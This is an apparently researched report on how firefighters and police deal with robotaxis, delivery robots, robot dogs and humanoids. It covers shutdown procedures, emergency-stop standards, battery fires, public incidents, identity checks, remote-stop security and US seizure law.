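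Zoox's 5,842-pound robotaxi needs skates under all four wheels whenever it can't move itself, because even the company's on-site team can't release the parking brake. Few fire engines are likely to carry suitable skates, so responders have to wait for a tow truck or push the vehicle and accept the damage. Waymo prefers a flatbed for its Jaguar, but tells responders who can't reach the company in an emergency to use whatever means are appropriate.

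If a damaged car is blocking the only way in and nobody is trapped, a crew may do better to move it before cutting anything. The crew should cut first if there is smoke, a damaged battery, or someone trapped. In either case, the crew should leave the chocks in place until it is ready to move the car, since a damaged car can still roll.

### When the battery is burning

Disconnecting a high-voltage battery doesn't put out a fire inside it, because the cells still hold their energy and a damaged cell can heat its neighbours until they burn too.

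Water is the main way to fight a battery fire because it cools the cells. Zoox says a fire in its robotaxi may need up to 40,000 gallons. A typical fire engine carries 500 to 1,000 gallons, so a crew would need 40 to 80 tankfuls, or a hydrant. Zoox also says foam won't put out a battery fire. It is worth calling the company's remote staff during a fire, partly because they can read the battery's condition while the vehicle is still connected.

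Waymo warns that a battery fire can take up to 24 hours to extinguish and suggests considering whether to let it burn while protecting the surroundings. Letting it burn is reasonable on an empty street but may be impossible in a garage or against an apartment building. The fire can also reignite, so Tesla wants crews to monitor the battery's temperature for at least 24 hours and store the car 50 feet from anything else.

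Unlike an ordinary electric car, a robotaxi might also drive away while burning. Zoox tells firefighters to call and confirm that autonomous mode is off. On a Jaguar robotaxi, opening a door ensures that it is off, though responders may have to break a window first. Firefighters should put on breathing apparatus before doing either, because the fumes are toxic.

### What training can achieve

The emergency medical service said the officer in Austin had "followed established protocol". He took two minutes, which compares well with the delays in San Francisco in 2023. Training seems to help when the vehicle and its operator respond as they should.

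Training enough people is hard, though. The 35,000 responders Waymo has trained are about 2% of the roughly 1.7 million firefighters and police officers in the United States. Most of the others don't yet work near a robotaxi, but Waymo was operating in ten cities and planned to add 20 more in 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive. To reach more responders, Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, launched a free online course on Waymo's vehicles. EMS1 reported that the course is self-paced and covers shutdowns and freeing trapped people.

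Officers also have a lot to remember. Waymo's guide to its early minivans ran to 41 pages, which Digital Trends described as something of a learning curve for police. Zoox's current plan, with its attached response guide, runs to more than 80 pages. An officer who meets a driverless vehicle twice a year will probably forget most of that, and may be worse off remembering the wrong company's procedure than remembering none.

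Procedures also change faster than most training cycles. Torc Robotics' *First Responder Quick Reference* (February 2026) gave a different emergency number from the company's July card, so a crew with a five-month-old printout might have dialled a number that nobody answered. California cleared Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, for deployment in November 2025, according to the company's *Advice Letter 0004*. The Ojai has its own guide, and its cables may not be where crews who trained on the Jaguar expect them.

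Training would probably work best if it focused on the few actions that most vehicles share. Five of the seven plans in the table include an instruction to chock the wheels. All seven list a number to call, and several contain a warning that a stationary vehicle may still be active. Responders could learn these habits once and look up the rest at the scene.

Responders have to identify the vehicle before they can look up the rest. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* led to a general guide for responders and a second guide for recognising the vehicles. Many vehicles also carry QR codes. Waymo's connects the responder to a specialist, while Tesla's opens the plan, so an officer used to Waymos who scans a Tesla during an emergency will get a document to read. Dispatchers could avoid that by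 sending crews the right card and phone number as soon as a caller identifies the vehicle.

Developers can also learn from first responders. Aurora's *Collaborating with first responders* describes more than 800 road tests with police and fire departments, and says their feedback influenced the design of the company's trucks. In 2023, San Francisco had similarly called for better-trained vehicles.

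### A common label or control

The industry has standardised its documents more than its hardware. The rescue sheets for Tesla's and Zoox's vehicles use the same ten headings in the same order, following ISO 17840, an international standard for such documents. A firefighter who knows the format can go straight to section 3 for the power and section 6 for fire. Waymo describes its remote teams using a category from a 2024 document by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that works with SAE International. These shared formats and terms help people write and read plans, but they don't standardise where switches are located on vehicles.

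A common light to show when an automated driving system is engaged would be the easiest addition. SAE already recommends a blue-green lamp for this in J3134. None of the seven plans describes one, though Zoox's green lights come close. If every operator used the same colour, the confusion between Kodiak's amber light and PlusAI's would matter much less.

If such a lamp broke or lost power, it would look the same as one that is off, so responders would also need a second signal that lights up only when the vehicle is being held still. Kodiak's beacons already work that way, and Zoox's purple lights partly do, since they show that autonomous mode is off while the high-voltage system is still on.

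A control that is the same on every vehicle would help more but be harder to agree on. McElearney wants rules that give responders more authority to "take control" of vehicles in an emergency. The current switches are yellow on Torc's dashboard, red on PlusAI's, red between the seats in some of Motional's cars, and inside a labelled box on Kodiak's trucks. A standard colour and position would cost little on a new design, but thousands of vehicles already on the road would need refitting.

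A responder can use Kodiak's switch to turn the system off without asking anyone, but according to Kodiak, it can't re-engage until the company's command centre authorises it. With Waymo's manual mode, a responder needs the company's permission before switching the car off. Kodiak's arrangement is worth copying because it is better for someone standing in front of a vehicle that might move. If nobody at the company answers a call, the truck stays parked.

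## Emergency stops on delivery robots, robot dogs and humanoids

Kodiak's switch works much like the emergency-stop button on a factory machine. Anyone who can reach the button can press it, and the machine stays stopped until someone deliberately releases the button. This kind of button suits a low delivery robot on wheels but works poorly on a humanoid, because a two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power.

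### What counts as an emergency stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for these buttons in ISO 13850. The standard's third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires this single-action stop to be available at all times. The stop must override the machine's other functions without interfering with other safety features, such as a mechanism for freeing a trapped person.

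Once someone presses the emergency stop, the robot must stay stopped until a person resets it by manually releasing the button. No start command may work before then, and releasing the button must not set the robot moving. Remote staff who think the emergency is over therefore can't restart a robot beside a firefighter while its button is still pressed in.

A call to a robotaxi's remote staff doesn't meet these requirements, because it takes several actions and the person who answers can say no.

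Two other requirements are easy to meet on a conveyor belt but hard on a walking robot. The machine has to stop "without creating additional hazards", and its designers have to make sure that people can press the button, for example when a hand is caught in the machine, without first considering whether that will make things worse.

ISO treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protection, and doesn't count it as a way to prevent an unexpected start. Factory workers normally disconnect a machine's power and lock the switch off before reaching inside. Pressing a robot's emergency stop button stops it, but may not immobilise it well enough for a responder to put an arm underneath. Tipping a small delivery robot onto its side so that its wheels are off the ground would probably be enough.

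### Three ways to stop a robot

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In category 1, the motors keep power while the machine brakes, then lose it once the machine has stopped. In category 2, the machine brakes to a stop and the motors stay powered.

Kiwibot's delivery robots make what amounts to a category 0 stop. According to Kiwibot's *Emergency Response Plan for the Operations on Stevenson University Campus* (2023), any sign of a possible collision directly cuts power to the motors, and the robot can't move again until a supervisor has checked the situation. A low, wheeled robot stays upright without power, but it could roll on a slope unless it has a brake that comes on when the power goes off. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, describes a similar problem in factories, where a vertical arm without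 a brake can drop under its own weight after a safe shutdown.

The red emergency button on a Universal Robots arm triggers a category 1 stop. The arm slows down in a controlled way and then loses power, which avoids the jerk of a sudden power cut.

Rainbow Robotics' *Stop category* describes a category 2 stop as one in which the arm brakes, holds its position under power and monitors itself. If the arm moves from that position, it makes a category 0 stop. The advantage is that the arm can go back to work as soon as the danger has passed.

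iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850, allows only category 0 and 1 stops for an emergency button, not category 2, presumably because a fault could make motors that still have power move again. A delivery robot that has halted on the pavement to wait for people to pass is therefore not in an emergency stop, even though it looks the same from outside.

### Stopping a robot dog by heartbeat

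An operator on the far side of a building site can't reach a stop button on the robot. A wireless button works from a distance, but its stop command won't arrive if the radio link has failed. Engineers address this with a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's device sends repeatedly to tell the robot it may keep running. The robot stops when the messages cease, so it also stops if the device crashes, its battery runs out or the signal is lost.

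Spot, the robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, is a good example because the company publishes the details for programmers. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the heartbeat works in four steps:

1. A program tells Spot how many devices have to check in, and how long each may stay silent. That limit is the timeout.
2. Each device registers with Spot.
3. The devices check in repeatedly. Each time, Spot sends a number and the device has to return it with every binary digit flipped, so 1011 becomes 0100.
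4. Spot allows power to its motors only while every device has checked in within its timeout and none has asked for a stop.

The flipped digits show that a working program is answering, rather than an old message repeating. A wrong answer doesn't reset the clock. The exchange tests the connection but wouldn't stop an attacker, since anyone can flip digits.

A registered device can send Spot either of two stop commands. CUT removes motor power immediately, like a category 0 stop. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes Spot try to halt and sit down before cutting motor power, like a category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that a sudden cut makes the robot drop, and encourages programmers to let it settle first where possible. Spot also drops if someone changes the list of devices while the motors are on.

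The timeout determines how far the robot can go after it loses contact. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, a robot with a three-second timeout could cover 4.5 metres, and one with a 30-second timeout could cover 45 metres. A short timeout is safer for anyone in the robot's path, but it also makes the robot sit down whenever the signal drops briefly, possibly in a doorway or on a staircase. Boston Dynamics lets the customer choose a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, which is more than 18 hours. Knowing that a robot has a heartbeat stop is therefore of little use to a responder who doesn't know the timeout.

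Boston Dynamics' code library lets programmers set a second timeout for cutting the power, presumably so that Spot can try to sit when the first timeout runs out but will lose power anyway if it still receives no signal.

The heartbeat stop has been optional since version 3.3 of Spot's software. Up to version 3.2, the robot's motors would not start unless someone had set it up. Another timer, described in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, gives customers more choice over what Spot does when contact fails. Spot can come to a controlled stop and turn off its motors, shut down its motors and computers at once, or start AutoReturn, which sends it back the way it came. A police officer therefore can't assume that a robot dog that has lost contact with its owner will stay put.

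Only a registered device can send Spot the stop command, so a responder has to use the button on the robot. According to *E-Stop*, a guide from DroneDeploy, whose software controls Spot, the button is at the rear of the body and cuts power to the motors. The responder has to reach behind a moving robot to press it, and the robot then drops. The drop is a fairly small hazard because Spot is low to the ground, provided that nobody has a hand or foot underneath.

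Heartbeats could also cause trouble in a large emergency. If a mobile network fails or becomes overloaded, every robot that depends on it for check-ins may stop at about the same time, wherever it is. Stopping protects pedestrians from unsupervised robots, but paramedics with a stretcher may then find the pavement full of machines that no remote operator can reach, much as ambulance crews found the streets of San Francisco during the 2025 blackout.

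### Why a humanoid has no simple safe state

After a stop, a machine must reach what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which it endangers nobody. For a delivery robot, that means it has braked and its motors are off. For the robot dog Spot, it means sitting on the ground. A standing humanoid has no equivalent, because it stays upright only by constantly making small corrections with its motors.

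If those corrections stop, the top of a robot 1.7 metres tall would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph. This rough estimate treats the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of height *L* that topples from its feet. Its centre of gravity falls by half its height, and all of that energy goes into rotation, so the top lands at a speed of √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A heavier robot of the same height would land at the same speed but hit with more force.

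A real humanoid whose joints go limp would probably crumple, so its head would land more slowly and closer to its feet. One with stiff joints would fall more like the rod. In both cases, a person pressing a button on its back is easily close enough to be hit.

The three categories of stop have quite different effects on the three kinds of robot:

| Stop | Wheeled delivery robot | Robot dog | Humanoid |
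|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: power off at once | Stops upright, but may roll on a slope if it has no brake | Drops from standing height | Topples or crumples |
| Category 1: controlled stop, then power off | Brakes, then stands without power | Sits, then goes limp | Has to kneel, sit or lie down before the power goes |
| Category 2: controlled stop, power kept on | Waits with live motors | Stands with live motors | Stays up only while it keeps balancing |

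Category 1 looks like the best choice for a humanoid, but kneeling takes a few seconds and needs working sensors, software and motors. A fault in one of those may be why somebody pressed the button. If a robot is thrashing because its balance software has failed, the same software is unlikely to lower it to its knees. A sensible design would let the robot try to kneel, then cut the power after a fixed time whether or not it has knelt.

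Even that compromise is wrong in some emergencies. A robot that has pinned someone against a wall should lose power immediately, because every extra second under power may make the injury worse. But if the robot is standing beside a patient on the ground, cutting power immediately could make it fall on them. A designer could fit two buttons, one for each case, but then the responder would have to choose between them, which ISO 13850 is meant to prevent.

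After a Category 2 stop, the arm that Rainbow Robotics describes cuts its power if it moves from its stopping position. A humanoid moves slightly all the time, so the same limit would make it fall almost at once. A looser limit might allow for this movement, but a firefighter who brushed past the robot could still trigger a fall.

Until humanoids can reliably lower themselves to the ground, responders should probably clear people from a circle wider than the robot's height before pressing its emergency stop, unless the robot is already hurting someone.

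### The unfinished standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard for machines of this kind, ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's proposal for it, the existing standards didn't cover them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now in a 2025 edition, didn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, didn't apply in industrial settings.

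In June 2026 the new standard was still a committee draft at stage 30.20, according to ISO's *Robotics*, which means the committee's members had started reviewing the text. A wider vote and a final approval normally follow, so publication is probably some way off. European adoption has begun in parallel. DIN, the German standards body, started its project on March 2, 2026, according to its own *Robotics*.

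The draft covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", and so might fall, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots elsewhere, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. A humanoid that greets customers outside a shop or patrols a station is not obviously a personal care robot, so it may be outside the scope of both.

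The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. Two identical humanoids in the same warehouse could therefore be subject to different rules because one walks by itself and a person steers the other remotely. A firefighter could not tell them apart by looking, and either would fall if it lost power.

The work is still worthwhile, because warehouses and factories will probably be where most people first work beside humanoids, and a stop that makers develop for those sites could also be used on robots in the street. The draft's scope doesn't guarantee this, though, and a police officer at a street market can't keep people behind a line on the floor as a factory can.

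### What has happened in public

Wheeled delivery robots have already got in the way of responders. On June 15, 2026, a police tactical team in Chandler, Arizona, was investigating a possible weapons incident when a DoorDash robot called Dot arrived with a food order. According to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, officers told it to turn around, but it kept moving towards the closed-off area. It stayed nearby while the team set off a flash-bang, a device that stuns people with light and noise.

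Prada (2026) reported in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene and Refused to Leave* that the police eventually called DoorDash and a technician took the robot away in a truck. Prada added that the robot had not directly interfered with the operation.

The legal writer Moritz reports that DoorDash said the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely. The video shows the robot first rolling towards the police, so that may be true only of the later part of the incident. It is also a poor defence of the design, because a robot waiting on the pavement inside a police cordon can get in responders' way, as the robotaxis that froze in front of fire engines did.

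An emergency-stop button would not have helped much in Chandler. To press it, an officer would have had to walk out near a house where someone might have had a weapon. The stopped robot would still have been in the wrong place. *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025) gives its weight as 350 pounds, which is too heavy for one or two officers to carry away. The police needed DoorDash to keep the robot out of the area, or to drive it away remotely once it was there.

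In Hollywood in spring 2026, about half a dozen police officers, firefighters and paramedics were helping a man who seemed to be having a mental health crisis. Two delivery robots approached from opposite directions and stopped face to face on the pavement nearby, according to a Futurism report that tentatively identified them as belonging to Serve Robotics. Each was apparently waiting for the other to move. A remote assistant could have resolved this by backing one of them up, but a stop button would only have kept them stuck.

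In Jersey City in 2025, a delivery robot run by Avride appeared to leave the scene immediately after a collision that injured a cyclist, and a bystander stopped it, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. An emergency stop button would have been useful because the bystander was close enough to press it, but the robot should have stayed where it was. Kiwibot's rule that a robot must wait for a supervisor after detecting a possible collision is the better design, and it is close to what Philip Koopman recommended for robotaxis after the Cruise crash.

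Groups of robots can also block a pavement. On August 31, 2026, several of Coco's delivery robots bunched together on a Chicago pavement as they left their station. Coco blamed a deployment error that made them all change route at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The robots got in a runner's way. An ambulance crew with a stretcher would have had to deal with them one by one, while Coco could presumably have moved them all from its control room.

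These cases are too few to show how often sidewalk robots obstruct responders. Chicago may produce the first useful numbers. It added a robot category to its 311 complaints system in December 2025, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. But the complaints will come mainly from residents, and paramedics who push a robot aside are unlikely to report it to 311.

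### What makers tell responders

Most of the delivery companies' plans rely on the operator's staff and don't describe a control that a responder can use:

| Robot | What a responder can use at the robot | What the operator's staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot | Nothing described | Stop it or drive it out of the way remotely; reach it in under three minutes |
| Starship | Nothing described | Disable it remotely or in person |
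| Serve | Nothing described in the company's announcement | Pause, reroute or disable it at any hour |
| Robomart RM5 | Stop button, power switch and brake release | Unlock it remotely; collect it |

Starship's *Emergency Response Plan* (2024), which covers Bowie State University in Maryland, says that a remote or local assistant can disable a robot. It gives an email address for safety questions and incident reports. Email is too slow for stopping a robot that is rolling towards a fire hose, though it may be fine for reporting a scratched car. Kiwibot prints a telephone number on each robot, which is better, and its staff were to reach any robot on the Stevenson campus within three minutes. That response time is realistic on a small campus but would be much harder to achieve across a city.

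Serve has staff on duty at all hours. Its director of government affairs, Diaz, says in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)* that the company briefs police and fire departments whenever it starts in a new city. Serve can reroute a robot as well as stop it, which is what the crew in Hollywood would have needed.

If nobody answers, responders can pick up some of these robots. Starship's robot weighs 36.5 kilograms empty and carries up to 10 kilograms of goods, so two people can lift it clear of a doorway. This works regardless of what the software is doing, though the wheels may spin if the robot still has power.

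Robomart gives responders far more control over its RM5, a 12-foot-long delivery vehicle that drives on the road at up to 25 mph. Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes a bright red emergency-stop button near the front right corner, beside a QR code that connects responders to the company. Pressing the button prevents the vehicle from driving. A switch behind a panel on the left side then disconnects the electrical system.

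To push the RM5 out of the way, a responder opens the charging-port cover behind the left rear wheel and holds the ignition switch for 20 seconds, which releases the brakes. Robomart tells responders to secure the wheels first. This step is easy to forget in a hurry, but without it the 2,205-pound vehicle can roll as soon as the brakes release, while the responder is right behind a wheel.

The RM5 shows that a driverless machine working in public can have an external stop button. Robomart reserves the button for authorised responders in emergencies, but its guide describes nothing that would prevent a passer-by from pressing it. Robomart has apparently decided to accept an occasional needless stop, which is an easier choice for a vehicle with no passengers.

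### Japan requires a button and Maryland requires a plan

Japan has required an emergency-stop device on sidewalk robots since April 1, 2023. The rule applies to "remotely operated small vehicles", a legal category created for low-speed delivery robots. According to the economy ministry's summary, *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, the device must work by a push button that people can easily operate from both the front and the rear, and the button must stand out from its surroundings in colour or brightness.

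In Japan, police officers may stop or move a robot to prevent danger. Operators must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before they start, and the notice must state where the stop device is on the robot and where the remote operator works. *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023), a circular from Kagoshima Prefectural Police to local officers, explains that the police need to know in advance whom to contact because nobody is beside the robot.

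The button is practical partly because the robots are slow and small. The government's plan for the law, in METI's *自動配送ロボット等の制度整備の検討状況について*, limited them to 6 kilometres per hour and to 120 centimetres in length and height, about the same as a powered wheelchair. An officer can catch one at a brisk walk. Dot would exceed both the size and speed limits, since it is five feet long or tall and can reach 20 mph, more than five times the permitted speed. At top speed it has about 125 times the kinetic energy of an empty Starship robot moving at the Japanese limit.

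Maryland's rules are among the more detailed in the United States. A 2021 law allows delivery robots of up to 550 pounds, not counting cargo, on pavements and roads. According to the Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices*, operators must file an emergency response plan at least 30 days before they begin. The plan should include procedures for disabling the robot and verify that it will yield to emergency vehicles and respond to people directing traffic, even when they send it the wrong way down a street. The department doesn't list a stop button among the requirements.

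The filed plans show that such a requirement can achieve little if nobody tests the answers. Maryland published Starship's and Kiwibot's plans despite their vague answers about yielding to emergency vehicles. Starship lists its robot's cameras, radar and other sensors and says that the robot avoids objects, but does not say whether it can recognise an ambulance or what it does when one arrives. Kiwibot says that its robot "could give priority" to emergency vehicles.

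One advantage of Maryland's approach is that a plan can cover moving the robot, fighting a battery fire and calling the operator, none of which a button can do. Japan's notice covers some of these tasks, and Japan also requires the button. Maryland's law doesn't seem to prevent the state from asking for both a plan and a button.

American cities have mostly regulated how many robots operate and where they stand. San Francisco Public Works issues testing permits for up to three robots per company and nine across the city, each for no more than 180 days before extensions. These limits make it less likely that a fire crew will encounter a robot, but they don't help a crew that does encounter one. The Los Angeles transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) defines a robot as parked only after it has been inactive for more than an hour. That may be reasonable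 for a robot waiting outside a restaurant, but an hour is far too long when a paramedic is working next to it.

About 100 robots from Coco and Serve operate in Chicago under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the city council renews it. If the council renews it, it could make an emergency stop button like Japan's a condition of the new permits, and the companies would have only about 100 robots to refit.

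## Who may stop or move a machine: identity, misuse and police powers

A stop button like Japan's works for anyone who can reach it, including a bored teenager or a protester. An operator can prevent this by requiring proof of identity, but a firefighter then has to provide it while an ambulance waits. Designers have to decide whether it is worse to let an unauthorized person use the control or to lock out a legitimate responder.

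### How companies check who is asking

Tesla has the stricter check, granting access to a robotaxi's controls only to responders in uniform who show a badge or official identification to the door-pillar camera. That probably works for a patrol officer in daylight, but it works much less well for a plain-clothes detective or a volunteer firefighter who drove straight from home. The employee watching the camera also has to judge badges from thousands of American agencies, most of which they will never have dealt with.

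Waymo asks callers to name their agency and to supply verification information "if requested". An employee who can hear sirens and shouting can therefore skip the verification, which may be why the officer in Austin got control of the car so quickly. But security then depends on one employee's judgement under pressure. The accounts of the Austin incident and the Redwood City fire don't separate the identity check from the other steps, so nobody outside the company can tell how long it takes.

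Both checks need a working connection, and neither company's plan describes a way to verify someone without one. The fallbacks are physical, such as opening a door, boxing the car in or cutting a cable, and involve no identity check. Anyone could therefore disable the car during a network failure, but a fire captain who needed to reverse it a few metres couldn't get permission.

There seems to be no public record of anyone posing as an officer to take over a robotaxi. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies don't publish the requests they refuse, and a successful deception might look like an ordinary call.

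A dispatch centre could confirm responders' identities more reliably than a camera can. In Austin, dispatchers already knew about the shooting when the Waymo blocked the ambulance, and they presumably knew which crews they had sent. If Waymo had received that information, its staff would only have had to check that the car was at the scene.

Parts of such a system exist. According to PERF's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), Austin's dispatch computer automatically emails the companies about critical fires. The city found this impractical for police calls, which change too quickly, and asked the companies to watch a social media feed instead. Companies can learn about incidents from a public feed, but they can't use it to confirm the identity of someone standing beside a car.

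Los Angeles has relied on personal acquaintance. Commander Craig Valenzuela told PERF that Waymo's police liaison picked up right away when he called. People who recognise each other's voices don't need a badge check, but this can't work for every officer on every shift. Valenzuela wants the industry to create a single call centre as more companies arrive. The centre could also keep one verified list of dispatch contacts, so that a small fire department wouldn't have to prove its identity to each company separately.

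### Cones, crowds and trapped passengers

In July 2023, a San Francisco firefighter put a traffic cone on a Cruise car's hood to keep it still. Activists used the same method that month, when a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to put cones on robotaxis before the state voted on expanding the service, according to Fortune (2024). Although a car stopped by a cone also blocks the street, the group complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles.

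Nobody appears to have published a count of the cars that activists stopped with cones. California's new reports on stranded vehicles may not provide one either, because although the California State Assembly paper describes the use of cones as deliberate immobilisation, the details it lists for the reports don't include whether someone stopped the car on purpose.

Other people have attacked the cars themselves. Fortune (2025) mentions slashed tyres, fireworks thrown into vehicles, and a man with a hatchet who chased Cruise cars, sometimes with passengers inside. During the Los Angeles protests of June 2025, people set fire to three Waymos in an area that firefighters would not enter without protection, the city's police chief told PERF. In San Francisco's Marina District, a crowd blocked an empty Waymo and climbed on it until police cleared a path just before 2 a.m., according to ABC7's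 *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*.

The more serious cases involve passengers. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two others in San Francisco, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. The software doesn't let riders take over the driving. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

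On May 9, two men stopped another Waymo in the city while Sherman Watson was riding in it. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson asked remote staff to move the car, but they refused, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026).

Waymo's rule is defensible, because a car that pushes past someone standing at its bumper could kill them, and a remote employee can't reliably tell an attacker from a bystander trying to help. But the rule already lets anyone stop a robotaxi and hold its passengers there for as long as that person stands next to it.

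Some riders who were harassed still preferred having no driver. Two men harassed Amina Green from in front of her Waymo in 2024, but she concluded that Waymo felt safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson sat in a Waymo in Los Angeles for about five minutes while five men on e-bikes banged on the windows. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. Fulop, by contrast, said he would avoid the service at night unless Waymo changed its policy.

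Waymo called Fulop's experience a "rare occurrence", and the 15 million trips it provided in 2025 support that. Even if a thousand of them had involved an attack of this kind, far more than the handful that reached the news, that would be one trip in 15,000. The risk is uneven, though, since the reported cases cluster in a few big cities and several happened at night. The people in these cases could also stop the car only while they stood there. A button that kept it stopped after they walked away might be misused more often.

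### The security of remote stops

A remote command can reach many cars from anywhere, so a stolen password or a dishonest employee could do far more damage than someone misusing a cone, who has to be there and stops only one car. In 2020, PERF and the research organisation RAND concluded from a workshop that police need a secure way to communicate with autonomous vehicles and their owners.

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county, tested what a manufacturer could do to its buses. It put a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but Yutong had access to its bus through a mobile connection for updates and diagnostics. That access included the system that controls the battery and power supply. According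 to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the manufacturer could therefore stop the bus or make it inoperable "in theory".

Yutong disagreed. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company called remote control "technically impossible" and said it updates buses only with the operator's approval and without affecting the vehicle control systems. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a company may be unable to steer or brake a bus remotely and still be able to cut its power. Requiring approval is also a weaker protection than having no remote connection, because it depends on everyone following the procedure. But Ruter demonstrated a possible means of remote interference and did not report that anyone had ever used it.

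The bus had only one connection to its critical functions, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter is adding firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. Robotaxi operators could inspect updates this way too, but an emergency stop has to reach the car without delay. A stop command therefore needs its own channel, restricted so that someone who breaks into it can't send the car anything else.

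The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that Waymo's overseas staff add a security risk because foreign laws and standards may apply to them, but it gives no example of a breach. An employee's level of control over the cars probably matters more than their location. Someone who can only suggest a path to a single car, which may reject it, has little power to cause harm from any country. It would be sensible to require a second person's approval for halting the whole fleet, since that could do a great deal of harm.

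The fail-safe rule that a machine should stop when it loses contact creates a security risk, because someone could deliberately disrupt the network and cause a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

### When a stop becomes a seizure

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures by the government, and a traffic stop is a seizure. Police normally stop a car by compelling its driver to halt. In *Automated Seizures* (2019), Joh asked how the law should treat stops when nobody is driving and police might halt a connected car remotely. Courts have not settled this question for robotaxis, but older Supreme Court decisions answer part of it.

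Police can seize the people in a car without touching it. In Brower v. County of Inyo (1989), the US Supreme Court held that police had seized a driver who crashed into their roadblock, because they had meant the roadblock to stop him. If an officer boxes in a robotaxi or orders its operator to halt it in order to detain the passenger, that would probably be a seizure too. A geofence that reroutes a robotaxi around a fire would not normally be one, because nobody is trying to detain the passenger.

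It is less clear whether a stop also seizes the passengers when police want only the car. In Brendlin v. California (2007), the court decided that a traffic stop seizes a private car's passengers as well as its driver. It treated taxis and buses as a separate question, which depends on whether a reasonable passenger would feel free to end the encounter. A robotaxi passenger is much like a taxi passenger. If an officer stops the car for running a red light, the passenger has done nothing wrong and could get out, unless the car is on a freeway or officers have surrounded it. An officer who has no interest in the passengers can remove most of the doubt by telling them they may leave.

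Taking over an empty robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is legally easier. It interferes with the company's property, but in South Dakota v. Opperman (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court said that police authority to remove vehicles obstructing traffic was beyond dispute. A California law, AB 1777, also allows emergency officials to move an autonomous vehicle or have it moved. An officer who kept the car for days to search its camera footage would need a different justification. Tesla and Waymo ask for a warrant, subpoena or similar legal document before they hand over data.

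### The San Mateo stop

A company can stop a car before police are involved, as Waymo did in San Mateo, California, on July 6, 2026. Two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking and firing a toy gun out of the window. Waymo disabled the car and called the police, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). Officers had received a report of a "firearm" and made a high-risk stop. Mehta's *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You* adds that they drew their guns. The police later released the teenagers to their parents.

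The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, and private companies only when they act for it. If Waymo decided on its own to stop the car, the seizure probably began only when officers arrived and gave orders. The department's spokesperson took a similar view, saying the occupants "had every right to exit the vehicle before police arrival". If a dispatcher had asked Waymo to hold the car, the seizure would have started earlier, and the police would have needed a lawful reason at that point.

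The two published accounts leave some doubt about the order of events. According to Mehta, a Waymo employee called the police first, and staff then disabled the car and routed it to a parking lot. Neither account suggests that police requested this. Still, a court would want to know exactly what the dispatcher said, so operators should record who asked for each stop and when.

The case also shows how much the police response depends on a remote employee's description. A report of a gel-bead toy would presumably have brought a calmer response than one of gunfire. But ignoring such reports would also be dangerous. In September, according to *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026), officers stopped a Waymo after an alert and arrested two juveniles with a loaded AR-style rifle.

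### Directing a car without touching it

Police already control automated cars by blocking their way and relying on them to avoid a collision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tesla Driver Falls Asleep, Autopilot Keeps Driving* describes a 2018 case in which California officers found a man asleep in a Tesla that was apparently driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. One patrol car held back the traffic behind while another pulled in front and gradually slowed until the Tesla stopped. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo tried to pass a line of traffic that the California Highway Patrol was holding on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back into the queue, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

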